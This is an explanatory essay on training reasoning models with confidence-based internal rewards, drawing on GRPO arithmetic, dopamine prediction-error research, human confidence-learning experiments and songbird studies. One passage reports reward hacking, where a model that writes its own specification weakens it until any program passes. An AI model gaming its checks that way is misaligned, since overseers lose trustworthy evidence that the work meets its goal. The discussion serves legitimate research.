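# Internal reward and answer checkers in the training of reasoning: what brains suggest about models rewarded for their own confidence

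## Where the reward for reasoning comes from

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers start with a model that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a procedure assigns that output a number called a reward, and a training rule makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a separate program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. This is a verifier reward. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to train without one by rewarding a model for its own confidence or for agreement among its own answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026)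 describes encouraging early gains from these methods and growing worry about runs that ended badly.

Rewarding a model for its own confidence seems less odd given that people get better at many things without anyone checking their answers. But people also hold beliefs more firmly than the evidence justifies, which is a reason to worry about this kind of reward. How far either observation applies to models depends on what the reward is in each case and where it comes from.

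### Policies, critics and prediction errors

In reinforcement learning, the learner is in some state at each moment and takes some action. The policy is what the learner does in each state, usually a set of probabilities over actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probabilities for that token. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

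The simplest training rule, REINFORCE, samples a run of actions and raises the probability of each in proportion to the reward that followed. It works, but its updates are noisy. If all the rewards are positive, every sampled action gets a push upward, and the difference between good and bad actions emerges only after many samples. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, which is the reward one would expect in that situation. The result, called the advantage, is positive when things went better than expected and negative when they went worse. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that subtracting the baseline reduces the variance of the update without changing its average direction.

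Many systems learn the baseline as they go. One component, the actor, holds the policy. Another, the critic, estimates the value of each state, meaning the reward still to come from there. The critic's estimates give an error at every step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(s) is the value of the state the learner has left, V(s′) is the value of the state it has reached, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that discounts later reward. The result is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected, with revised expectations about the future included. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, and after a move it raises the estimate to 0.8. With γ at 1 and no reward yet, the error is +0.3, and that move becomes more likely. The learner can therefore learn from its own estimates before any reward arrives,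 as *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* points out for both brains and algorithms. The game eventually ends in a win or a loss, and that result corrects the estimates.

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea to animal psychology, starting with Edward Thorndike's cats, which solved puzzles by trial and error and repeated whatever had a pleasant outcome. Leon Kamin later showed that pairing an event with a reward is not enough for learning. He first taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome, then added a second cue alongside it. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, although it came just as reliably before the outcome, because the outcome no longer surprised them.

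In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many of the neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine in the macaque midbrain fire in a pattern much like δ. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one, did not change when a fully expected reward came, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. In a later causal test, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to switch on dopamine neurons in rats during a version of Kamin's experiment, and the rats now learned about the added cue. These findings make dopamine the best-known carrier of a reward prediction error.

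The match has limits, which Dudhabhate and Costa discuss at length. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and the activity of many does not look like an error signal at all. Dopamine release can ramp up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the textbook formula does not predict, though a modified version does. The experiments that are hardest to fit are those in which dopamine supports learning without any reinforcement. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field may be moving toward a new theory. It still seems safe to make the narrower claim that much of the dopamine signal behaves like reward received minus reward expected, and that artificially producing the signal produces learning.

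Some neuroscientists also find the actor and the critic in the brain. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* describes dopamine errors as a signal that can update the choice of actions in the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* formalises the proposal that the ventral striatum acts as the critic and the dorsal striatum as the actor, and that both learn from the same error.

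### A thought as an action

An animal in a maze acts by turning left or right, but a reasoning model's action can be a page of working. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) formally treats a model's written reasoning and final answer to a single question as one action, followed by one reward.

The reward depends on the answer, but the training rule applies the resulting advantage to every token of the response. If a response sets up an equation, contains two errors that happen to cancel out, and ends on the right number, training makes all of its steps more likely, including both errors. Training favors good steps over bad ones only over many responses, because helpful steps appear more often in responses that end well. The procedure doesn't require the written reasoning to have produced the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable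 or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, and part of its method is to give a second model the question and the reasoning and have it predict the answer.

One response to the problem is to reward individual steps. Yang and colleagues describe Math-Shepherd, a method that takes a piece of reasoning cut off partway, has a model complete it many times, and scores the last step by the fraction of completions that reach the known answer. If eight of ten completions reach the answer from one step but only two of ten from the next, the later step was probably a mistake. Scoring each step still depends on knowing the correct answer.

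In machine learning, then, "a thought is an action" is a definition, but applied to people it is an analogy. The dopamine experiments described above involved cues and rewards, so they do not show whether reward strengthens a line of reasoning as it strengthens a lever press.

### Four answers to one question

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Bay and Yearick (2026) call the workhorse of this kind of training in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The older Proximal Policy Optimization usually needs a critic, a value model about as large as the language model itself, which takes up memory and computing time. GRPO does without one by taking its baseline from a group of answers to the same question.

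Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The trainer samples four responses from the model, each with its own reasoning, and they end in 210, 210, 190 and 200. The right answer is 210, so the checker returns the marks 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean mark is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5. Each mark lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and dividing by it gives the advantages, +1, +1, −1, −1. The training rule then adjusts the model, token by token, to make the two responses ending in 210 more likely and the other two less likely. A cap on how much any one update can count and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the change small.

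The same arithmetic covers every result that a group of four can have:

| Right answers | Mean mark | Spread | Advantage of a right response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | none | no update |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | no update | none |

The mean mark in GRPO acts like the expected reward in a reward prediction error. A right answer counts for much more on a question the model usually gets wrong than on an easy one. Unlike dopamine neurons, GRPO takes its expectation from the current group of responses, with no learned memory of earlier rewards, and it gives a whole response a single error instead of one at each moment.

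A group of answers produces no update if all of them are right or all are wrong. If the model solves a question with probability p, this happens to a group of size G with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick calculated that it would happen to 44 per cent of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. For a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, it would happen to about two groups in three. They calculate that such a problem needs 69 responses for the average update to come within 5 per cent of what a very large group would give, compared with 11 for a problem the model solves half the time.

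Trainers disagree about whether to divide by the spread. The division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. On Big-Math, by Bay and Yearick's count, it raises their share of the training signal from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. Some trainers regard this as a bias and leave the division out. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a drawback of leaving it out: a question with many wrong answers and one or two right ones loses weight, and those rare successes may be the most useful signal. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, describes training that drops the division and discards the unanimous groups.

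GRPO receives rewards only as a list of numbers. Yang and colleagues separate the source of the reward, which defines the goal of training, from the optimiser, which uses the reward to update the model. A trainer can therefore replace the answer checker with a confidence score and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

### What a checker can mark

*Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes a reward based on each response's format, correctness, length and consistency of language. The reasoning must sit between one pair of markers, and the answer to a mathematical question must appear in a box. A response that breaks the format gets 0 and is not graded further, while one that follows it gets 0.1 and is then checked for correctness. So even a verifier reward usually has a part that does not depend on whether the answer is right.

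The gains have been large. In the comparison that Liu and colleagues compiled, reinforcement learning alone raised the smaller Magistral model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 32.2 to 65.8 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 71.0 per cent on the same test, against 39.2 per cent for the model it started from. The AIME has short, checkable answers, much like the training material, and Liu and colleagues note a continuing debate over how much such training adds to what the model had already learned from text. Later systems were trained on a wider range of tasks. In one stage of training for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia combined mathematics, code, search, office work, safety and chat, with 16 responses to each prompt.

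An answer checker can reject a correct solution because of how the answer is written, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, so trainers add symbolic simplification or a second model to read the answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that, in a comparison over 450 training steps, model-based checkers on scientific and mathematical tasks beat plain mathematical matching by 2.0 per cent on average. A pass-or-fail mark also cannot rank failures. According to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), when a model must write a program and prove it correct, nearly every early attempt fails, and a proof one step short earns the same mark as a program that does not compile. The paper proposes rewarding the share of the proof's requirements that an attempt meets.

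The same paper describes a worse problem, which arises when the model also writes the specification. A proof checker confirms only that the program meets the specification, so the model can earn reward by making the specification easier to meet. For example, it can weaken the condition until any program would meet it, which leaves the proof valid but worthless. An outside check protects against error only to the extent that it tests for what people want.

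Much of what people want from models can't be checked against a right answer. Yang and colleagues list creative writing, open-ended questions, and long interactions with software or other agents, where several outcomes may be acceptable and the quality of each depends on context. For such tasks, trainers use learned judges. Step 3.5 Flash, for example, uses a second reasoning model that estimates how likely one response is to win against another. Other tasks have right answers that are hard to obtain. He and colleagues argue that answer keys take more human work as models improve, because further progress needs harder problems, and that reliable keys may not exist near the limits of human expertise. The case for internal reward rests mainly on this argument and doesn't depend on the comparison with brains.

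### Three things called internal

The word "internal" has at least three uses in this field, and an argument from brains to models can slide from one to another.

In its widest use, "internal reward" covers any reward computed inside the learner, and all reward in a brain is internal in this way. Food is an event in the world, but the signal that strengthens the behaviour which led to it arises in the animal's nervous system. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) calls the event a reward and the inner stimulus a reward signal. Hunger shows why this distinction is needed. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) classes it as internal in its source yet extrinsic, because the outcome that counts comes from the environment. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, take an evolutionary view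 and find a continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic reward signals, with no hard line. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nature supplies organisms with no reward function, so evolution must have produced preferences of some kind. We therefore learn very little from the fact that brains make their own reward, which is as true of a rat working for food pellets as of a pianist practising alone.

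A much narrower use of the term covers reward computed from the current policy. He and colleagues sort these rewards into two families. One scores certainty, or how strongly the model's probabilities favour the tokens it produces. The other scores agreement. In majority-vote reward, for example, the trainer samples many responses to a question and rewards those whose final answer is the most common one. Neither family uses an answer key. Training on either kind of score changes the probabilities that produce the next score. Hunger works differently, because an animal's confidence that it has eaten does not fill its stomach.

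Reward from an independent evaluator inside the same system falls between these, because the evaluator's standard does not change with the behaviour it judges. A student who solves an equation and then substitutes the solution back into it is using such an evaluator. Both steps happen in the same head, but a habit of careless solving does not change what counts as the two sides being equal. He and colleagues class a model's verification of its own solutions as an "external" reward because the signal comes from the difference in difficulty between producing a solution and checking one, even though the same model may do both. Yang and colleagues treat systems in which one model both writes and grades answers as borderline cases, to be settled by asking what evidence still anchors the grader. If the grader changes with every round of training and nothing anchors it, its grades come close to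 being one more reading of the policy.

Internal reward is a sensible name for any reward computed from the learner's own state or outputs with no outside check of correctness. This definition excludes food but includes both reward computed directly from the policy and reward from an independent evaluator in the same system. These two differ in whether the standard stays fixed while the behaviour changes.

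### Confidence, calibration and entropy

Confidence is a learner's estimate of how likely it is to be right. A person can state it as a percentage or show it by the size of a bet. Some psychologists think that people who practise without feedback learn from a confidence prediction error, which is their current confidence minus the confidence they expected. For a language model, confidence can mean what the model writes when asked how sure it is, or something a researcher computes from its probabilities. Yang and colleagues caution that such measures describe different things and may not rank a set of answers in the same order.

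Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. Calibration doesn't require skill. Someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated without knowing any of the answers. Overconfidence is confidence higher than accuracy, and a learner can become more overconfident while becoming more accurate. If accuracy rises from 60 to 70 per cent while confidence rises from 60 to 95 per cent, the gap between them grows from zero to 25 points.

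Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, summed over all the options, and the unit is the bit when the logarithms are base 2. Four equally likely next tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, two equally likely ones have 1 bit, and two with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent have about 0.47 bits. Entropy is low when most of the probability falls on a few options. Self-certainty, another score that trainers have used as a reward, measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over a response, so it generally rises as entropy falls.

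Yang and colleagues stress that neither number is the probability that the answer is right. Both describe the model's next token, and most tokens in a piece of reasoning are grammar, copied figures and stock phrases, which the model can predict with little uncertainty. In a response of 100 tokens, for example, 99 might have an entropy of 0.01 bits, and one, where the model chooses between adding and subtracting, an entropy of 1 bit. The average would be about 0.02 bits. By that measure the model looks almost certain, even though it was equally likely to add or subtract at the step that decides the answer.

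## People who learn without feedback

A language model's self-certainty is an average over all the tokens in a response, but a person can report a single confidence in a single decision. Psychologists have used such reports to study the old puzzle of how people improve at some tasks without being told whether they are right. Most of this work concerns perceptual learning, the improvement that comes with practice at difficult judgements of sight or hearing. *Spatial Frequency Tuning and Transfer of Perceptual Learning for Motion Coherence* (2019) describes earlier studies as divided, with feedback helpful or even necessary in some and unnecessary in others. *Flexible structure learning under uncertainty* (2023) tested how people learn the regularities in sequences of symbols. Without feedback, 12 of 15 people improved, compared with 17 of 18 who got true feedback and 10 of 18 who got random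 feedback unrelated to their answers. These groups are too small to show how much true feedback adds.

### Learning to see fainter stripes

Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* that confidence takes the place of missing feedback. They showed 29 young women a patch of blurred stripes in visual noise for a tenth of a second, to one side of where they were looking. The stripes leaned 20 degrees clockwise or counterclockwise from a reference axis, either vertical or horizontal, and each participant had to say which way. Before answering, she moved a slider to show how sure she was. The researchers asked for confidence first because people tend to grow surer of a choice once they have made it. No one told her at any stage whether she was right.

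About a week before training, the researchers measured how much contrast each participant needed to answer correctly 80 per cent of the time. Training then took place in a brain scanner and used only one of the two axes. On half of the training trials, the computer kept adjusting the contrast to hold accuracy near 80 per cent, so learning had to show up as a fall in the contrast that participants needed. That contrast fell from 8.64 per cent in the first run of trials to 7.68 per cent in the ninth. When the researchers tested both axes a day later, participants needed less contrast than before on the trained axis (p < 0.001), while the contrast they needed on the other had hardly changed (p = 0.68). Part of the gain on the trained axis remained after ten weeks.

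This was a real gain in skill without feedback, but confidence may not have produced it. Seeing a stimulus many times sometimes improves performance by itself, and the experiment had no comparison group that saw the same stripes without judging them.

The case that confidence drove the learning rests on a model. In it, some units respond to clockwise stripes and others to counterclockwise ones, and both groups connect to two units that make the decision. After each trial the model computes a confidence prediction error, which is the confidence on that trial minus the expected confidence, a running average of the participant's earlier ratings. A positive error strengthens the connections that contributed to the decision, and a negative error weakens them.

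This rule can sharpen vision only if people tend to be more confident when they are right, as they were here. Accuracy was close to chance on the least confident trials and rose steadily with confidence. A confident mistake still strengthens the wrong connections, but confident right answers were more common. When Guggenmos and colleagues fitted the model to each person's choices and ratings, the helpful connections grew stronger over the training session and the misleading ones grew weaker. Both changes were larger in people whose thresholds fell faster.

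The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for nerve cell activity. Activity in the ventral striatum rose with expected confidence at the start of a trial and with the confidence prediction error when the stripes appeared. A signal for this error also appeared in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that supplies the striatum with dopamine. Reward prediction errors appear in scans of the same two regions. People with a stronger error signal in the left ventral striatum also learned more (r = 0.40, p = 0.016), though the p value comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. The relation was weaker on the right side (p = 0.080).

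The reviewers of *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, whose comments eLife published with the replies, doubted the parallel with dopamine because the supposed error signal came when the stripes appeared and not at any later outcome. They suggested that the signal might simply mark a surprisingly visible stimulus. Guggenmos and colleagues answered that there was no later outcome, and that the striatal signal remained after they accounted for the strength of the stripes. They also reported that participants' average confidence had no relation to how much they learned (r = 0.07). This fits a learning rule based on departures from expectation, and it counts against the simpler idea that confident people learn more. They conceded that fMRI "cannot provide causal evidence". There is no counterpart here to Steinberg's experiment with rats,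 in which switching on dopamine neurons produced learning.

### Three trials with the scratch card covered

*The value of confidence* (Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from vision to choices about money. Its 64 participants completed 11 blocks of 27 trials, without brain scans. Each block introduced five unfamiliar symbols, each with its own average payoff in euros, which participants had to discover. On every trial, they chose between two symbols and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. In the first phase of a block, a virtual scratch card then showed what the chosen symbol had paid. In the second phase, which lasted 5, 10 or 15 trials, the card stayed covered, but participants knew that the hidden payoffs still counted towards their earnings. The card showed payoffs again in the third phase. Two control blocks had no covered phase.

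The model for the covered phase keeps an expected confidence, c̄, and a value, v, for each symbol. After a choice made with confidence c, it makes three calculations:

Δ = c − c̄

c̄ ← c̄ + αΔ

v ← v + γΔ

Δ is the confidence prediction error, and the arrow means that the quantity on the left takes a new value. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly expected confidence follows recent experience. The number γ converts the error into euros, and the model adds the result to the value of the chosen symbol only. The next time the person has to choose between symbols A and B, the probability of choosing A is

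P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(v_A − v_B)))

where β sets how strongly a difference in value steers the choice. With β at 0 the person chooses at random.

On average, the values that fitted the participants best were α = 0.14, γ = 8.3 and β = 0.27, with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that after the first phase a participant values A at 20 euros and B at 18, and has an expected confidence of 0.50. She will choose A 63 per cent of the time. Suppose the same pair then comes up three times while the card is covered:

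| Trial | Choice | Confidence | Expected confidence | Prediction error | New value of A | New value of B | Chance of choosing A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.70 | 0.500 | +0.200 | 21.66 | 18.00 | 73% |
| 2 | A | 0.80 | 0.528 | +0.272 | 23.92 | 18.00 | 83% |
| 3 | B | 0.30 | 0.566 | −0.266 | 23.92 | 15.79 | 90% |

On the third trial she happens to pick B and feels unsure, so B loses value and A pulls further ahead. Her chance of choosing A has risen from 63 to 90 per cent, though she hasn't seen a single coin. She is now right far more often if A really does pay more, but if B pays more, her rate of correct choices has fallen from 37 to 10 per cent over the three trials, and she would feel surer of her choices.

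### Surer, but no more accurate

While the card was covered, accuracy stayed flat (p = 0.726) but confidence rose (p = 0.002). Participants could learn the task when they saw the payoffs, because accuracy rose from 63 per cent in the first phase to 77 per cent in the third.

The rest of the behavioural evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract lists more consistent choices as a finding, but the test for this gave a p value of 0.064, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The hypothesis also required participants' ratings of good and bad symbols to move apart from before to after the covered phase, and they did not (p = 0.522). An exploratory analysis found some separation in the longer covered phases. Confidence in the third phase was slightly higher after a covered phase than in the control blocks (0.58 against 0.55), but the p value of 0.032 fits a one-tailed test, and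 a two-tailed test would give about 0.06.

Performance may have improved with the stripes but not with the symbols because each patch of stripes gives new evidence, and confidence helps to separate the clear views from the poor ones. A covered scratch card gives no evidence about which symbol pays, so confidence in a choice can only come from beliefs the person already holds. Learning from that confidence strengthens those beliefs, whether they are right or wrong.

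The argument that confidence had any effect during the covered phase depends mostly on a comparison of six models. In the first three, values stayed the same, decayed, or rose by a fixed amount for the chosen symbol after every choice. Two more used confidence prediction errors, with either a separate expected confidence for each symbol or a single one for all of them. The sixth, which Ptasczynski and colleagues added after the fact, kept values fixed and assumed that people tend to repeat their choices. The model with a single expected confidence, used in the worked example, predicted choices best even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

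The idea that choices strengthen values also predicts that accuracy will rise, because early preferences are right more often than not. The data did not show this rise, but in simulations it was at most one percentage point over ten trials, probably too little for this experiment to detect. Only the habit model predicted flat accuracy, and it could not explain why confidence rose. The three models in which choices strengthen values behaved so similarly that Ptasczynski and colleagues found no decisive test between them. They acknowledge that the effects may be subtle or a false positive.

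People whose values changed quickly in response to real payoffs also had values that changed more in response to confidence (r = 0.52), as one would expect if the same mechanism handled both. Cognitive dissonance is an older explanation for why choosing something makes people like it more. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices. Dissonance should be greatest after a hard choice made with little confidence, whereas the confidence model predicts that a symbol gains most value after a confident choice. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations, but Ptasczynski and colleagues found that almost no studies of this effect had looked at confidence.

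### When half the answers come back marked

In *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals*, Balsdon, Pisauro and Philiastides (2024) studied people who got feedback only some of the time, as often happens outside the laboratory. The 23 participants watched a cloud of moving dots for about a third of a second and decided whether it was drifting left or right. They then had one second when they could bet on their answer, which doubled the point they would win or lose. They saw their points on half of the 300 trials, in random order. On the others, they saw two question marks and had to estimate their points.

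The task got harder as people improved. The share of dots moving in the same direction fell by about ten percentage points between the first block and the last, and participants' ability to tell left from right did not reliably drop. People therefore learned, but the gain could have come entirely from the trials with feedback, so the experiment cannot show that people improve without it.

The evidence for learning from confidence is more indirect. When the same direction of motion appeared again after a trial with question marks, participants were more likely to repeat their previous response if they had bet on it. This could happen without any learning, because people bet more often when they are right, and someone who is right twice about the same stimulus gives the same response twice. Balsdon and colleagues simulated learners who used only the explicit feedback, and these did not reproduce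 the difference, though the margin was narrow (p = 0.046). A model comparison also favoured a model that learned from confidence on every trial, including those with feedback, over two that used it less or not at all.

On trials without feedback, that model's learning signal is confidence itself, with nothing subtracted, rather than the confidence prediction error from the worked example. Balsdon and colleagues say they wanted only to show that confidence plays a part, and did not try to find the exact rule. So their study supports learning from confidence in general, but it isn't a second confirmation of the Berlin researchers' equations.

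The brain results don't match exactly either. The Glasgow team recorded EEG (the brain's electrical activity) and fMRI at the same time, because EEG can separate events a fraction of a second apart and fMRI can locate them. They found the pattern of EEG activity shortly after the decision that best distinguished trials with a bet from trials without one. The pattern reappeared when the question marks came up, and its strength then correlated with activity in the left dorsal striatum. Explicit feedback correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, where Guggenmos and colleagues had found their confidence signal. One possible reason for the difference is that trials in the earlier experiment had no separate outcome stage, so any response to the confidence of the moment had to coincide with the stimulus.

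Another structure deep in the brain, the external globus pallidus, responded to confidence after the decision and to explicit feedback later. Balsdon and colleagues suggest that it combines the two. They formed this hypothesis after seeing the data and describe the effect as small.

### Knowing when one is right

If confidence stands in for feedback, people whose confidence tracks their accuracy more closely should learn more without being told the answers. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* (Hainguerlot, Vergnaud and de Gardelle, 2018) illustrates this with a radiologist who wants to know whether exposure to a chemical raises the risk of cancer, but never learns which of her diagnoses were correct. If she is confident exactly when she is right, she can give more weight to the diagnoses she is sure of when she compares exposed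 patients with the rest. Confidence unrelated to her accuracy would add no information to the diagnoses.

Researchers in Paris asked 65 people to judge which of two circles held more dots. In one session of 512 trials, participants rated their confidence after every answer, which the researchers used to measure how well each person could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In a separate session of 600 trials, without feedback or confidence ratings, one of three shapes appeared before each pair of circles. One shape was followed by the left answer three times in four, another by the right answer three times in four, and the third did not predict the answer. At the end, 35 people correctly matched all three shapes to these patterns. They scored 0.97 on the measure from the confidence session, where 1 is ideal, against 0.76 for the other 30. The relation held after the researchers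 allowed for memory and for accuracy early in the session.

The successful learners were right on 80 per cent of trials when the shape pointed the right way and on 66 per cent when it misled them, while the shape made no difference to the others. But across all 65 people, self-knowledge did not correlate with accuracy (r = −0.02), and it was linked to better accuracy only after statistical adjustment for other differences between people. The study compared individuals and did not change anyone's self-knowledge, so something else that good judges of their own answers have in common could explain the result. Still, the result comes from a different laboratory and shows that people can learn this way without rating their confidence as they go.

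None of these later studies repeats the stripes experiment. The one by Ptasczynski and colleagues, which shares two researchers with that experiment, extends the proposal to a different kind of learning.

Learning without feedback can also fail. In their reply to the reviewers, Guggenmos and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Aaron Seitz and colleagues, who had expected that mixing easy trials with hard ones would help people judge their own answers. Instead, the mixture abolished the learning. The confidence model provides one explanation. Suppose a run of easy trials has raised expected confidence to 0.9, and a person then perceives a hard stimulus unusually well, with a confidence of 0.6. That is excellent for such a hard stimulus, but the prediction error is −0.3, so the model weakens the connections that worked. Similar mixing also impairs practice with feedback, so the failure doesn't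 single out confidence as the cause. It does suggest that learning from one's own confidence works best when the difficulty is steady enough that a rise in confidence reflects better perception rather than an easier trial.

### Where the confidence came from

In most of these experiments the participants had earlier contact with right answers. The people choosing symbols had seen real payoffs for 9 to 18 trials before the card was covered, and their confidence grew out of those trials. In the category-learning experiment in *Striatal activations signal prediction errors on confidence* (Daniel and Pollmann, 2012), which came before the Berlin work, some trials supplied the correct label. Even the women judging stripes first practised on 128 trials at full contrast, where the answer was easy to see. Guggenmos and colleagues thought this knowledge of what a clear stimulus looks like made self-generated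 feedback possible. So the experiments show people extending a standard they had first learned from outside feedback or clear examples.

Feedback can also change confidence without changing skill. *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers manipulated the feedback people received during training. Afterwards, participants' confidence differed depending on that feedback, even on a different task, but their accuracy and speed did not. A learner who then relied on that confidence would be learning from the earlier feedback, including its errors.

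How well people recover from misleading feedback seems to vary. *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task* (2023) tested fine judgements of whether two lines are out of alignment. In one experiment, accuracy rose again after the biased feedback stopped, although nobody corrected the participants. In another, it didn't. The paper suggests the difference was how clearly people could tell the categories apart, since a fuzzy boundary gave them no firm standard to return to.

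It is also unclear whether confidence is rewarding in the ordinary sense. A model can fit choices well with a confidence term in place of the usual reward term, but a good fit doesn't show how the choices felt. Activity in the ventral striatum isn't conclusive either, because a region that responds to reward may also respond to other things. The closest evidence Guggenmos and colleagues offer is a 2015 study by Mareike Clos and colleagues, which found that people rate a trial as more pleasant when they are more confident about it. It is still unclear whether that pleasure contributes to learning.

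The reviewers suggested a more direct experiment, which Guggenmos and colleagues left for future work. It would vary the brightness of a stimulus, which may change how sure people feel without changing how often they are right. If learning followed the shift in confidence, that would greatly strengthen the case that confidence itself drives learning. The experiment would also show whether confidence can lead people to learn the wrong thing.

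## Self-evaluation, curiosity and expected success in recordings and brain scans

Researchers have run something close to that experiment on songbirds. They changed how a bird's singing sounded to the bird without changing the singing, then tracked its dopamine neurons and its later songs. Birdsong is one of the clearest cases of an animal teaching itself a skill. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor, usually his father, by about 35 days of age, then practises until his own song settles into a fixed form at around 90 days. He gets no food for singing well, and *Intrinsic motivation for singing in songbirds is enhanced by temporary singing suppression* notes that males living alone still sing hundreds of songs a day. But he has to hear himself, and finches that lose their hearing when young never learn a normal song.

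### Dopamine when a song goes wrong

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons respond to a bird's mistakes the way they respond to missing food. While 26 adult finches sang, a computer played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over one chosen syllable, on average in 44 per cent of renditions. The snippet was as loud as normal song and had similar frequencies, so the bird seemed to hear itself get the syllable wrong.

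Gadagkar and colleagues recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, and 17 responded to the distortions. The firing of these 17 fell by 75 per cent on average shortly after a distortion. When the bird reached the same syllable and no distortion came, their firing rose by 77 per cent. An unpleasant noise might also make neurons pause, so the researchers played recordings of the bird's song, with and without distortion, while the bird was silent. The neurons' firing no longer differed between the two, so the distortion counted as an error only when the bird was singing.

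The response was also specific to the vocal system. The researchers could trace 14 of the 125 neurons to Area X, a part of the basal ganglia that finches need to learn song, and 13 of those 14 carried the error signal. According to *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, fewer than 15 per cent of the dopamine neurons in this region project to the vocal system. Many of the others responded to bursts of noise but did not carry the error signal.

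A second experiment tested whether the neurons took expectation into account. In ten birds, the computer distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable scores 1 and a distorted one 0, the expected scores are 0.5 and 0.8, and a clean rendition gives a prediction error of +0.5 or +0.2. Firing rose by 67 per cent after a clean rendition of the first syllable and by 22 per cent after a clean rendition of the second, so the larger rise followed the more surprising success. By the same arithmetic, firing should have fallen further when the rarely distorted syllable was distorted (−0.8 against −0.5), but the falls were about equal, at 63 and 59 per cent. Gadagkar and colleagues point out that the firing of dopamine neurons also scales weakly with disappointment in experiments with food.

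The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017), an account by members of the team, explains that a bird therefore compares its song with the memorised template and compares the result with the quality it has come to expect from recent practice.

In birds, at least, corrupting the evidence used in self-evaluation is also enough to teach the wrong thing. In four finches whose songs had nothing wrong with them, the computer distorted a syllable only when the bird sang it at a low pitch, and the birds began to sing it higher. When the computer switched to distorting high-pitched versions, they sang it lower.

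### Real practice

The errors created by distorted feedback are artificial, and these birds already knew their songs. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) followed six juvenile males from day 61 to day 100 and measured dopamine in Area X with a fluorescent sensor. They used 124 acoustic measurements to calculate how far each rendition of a syllable was from the bird's eventual adult version, then compared that distance with the average for the previous 11 renditions.

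In 24 of the 25 syllables, dopamine rose after renditions closer to the adult song than recent ones, and in all 25 it fell after renditions further from it. Over the next several hundred renditions, the song tended to move in the acoustic direction that had accompanied high dopamine. Dopamine also matched the difference between present and recent performance better than the distance from the adult song.

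Measuring quality against the bird's own adult song is a problem because, if dopamine shapes song, the adult song will reflect the dopamine signal whether or not that signal had anything to do with the tutor. A further analysis helps by comparing the juvenile's song with the tutor's. While a juvenile was adding a feature of the tutor's syllable to his own, the renditions that contained the feature came with more dopamine. Kasdin and colleagues also say that proving causation will require switching dopamine on or off during particular syllables in young birds.

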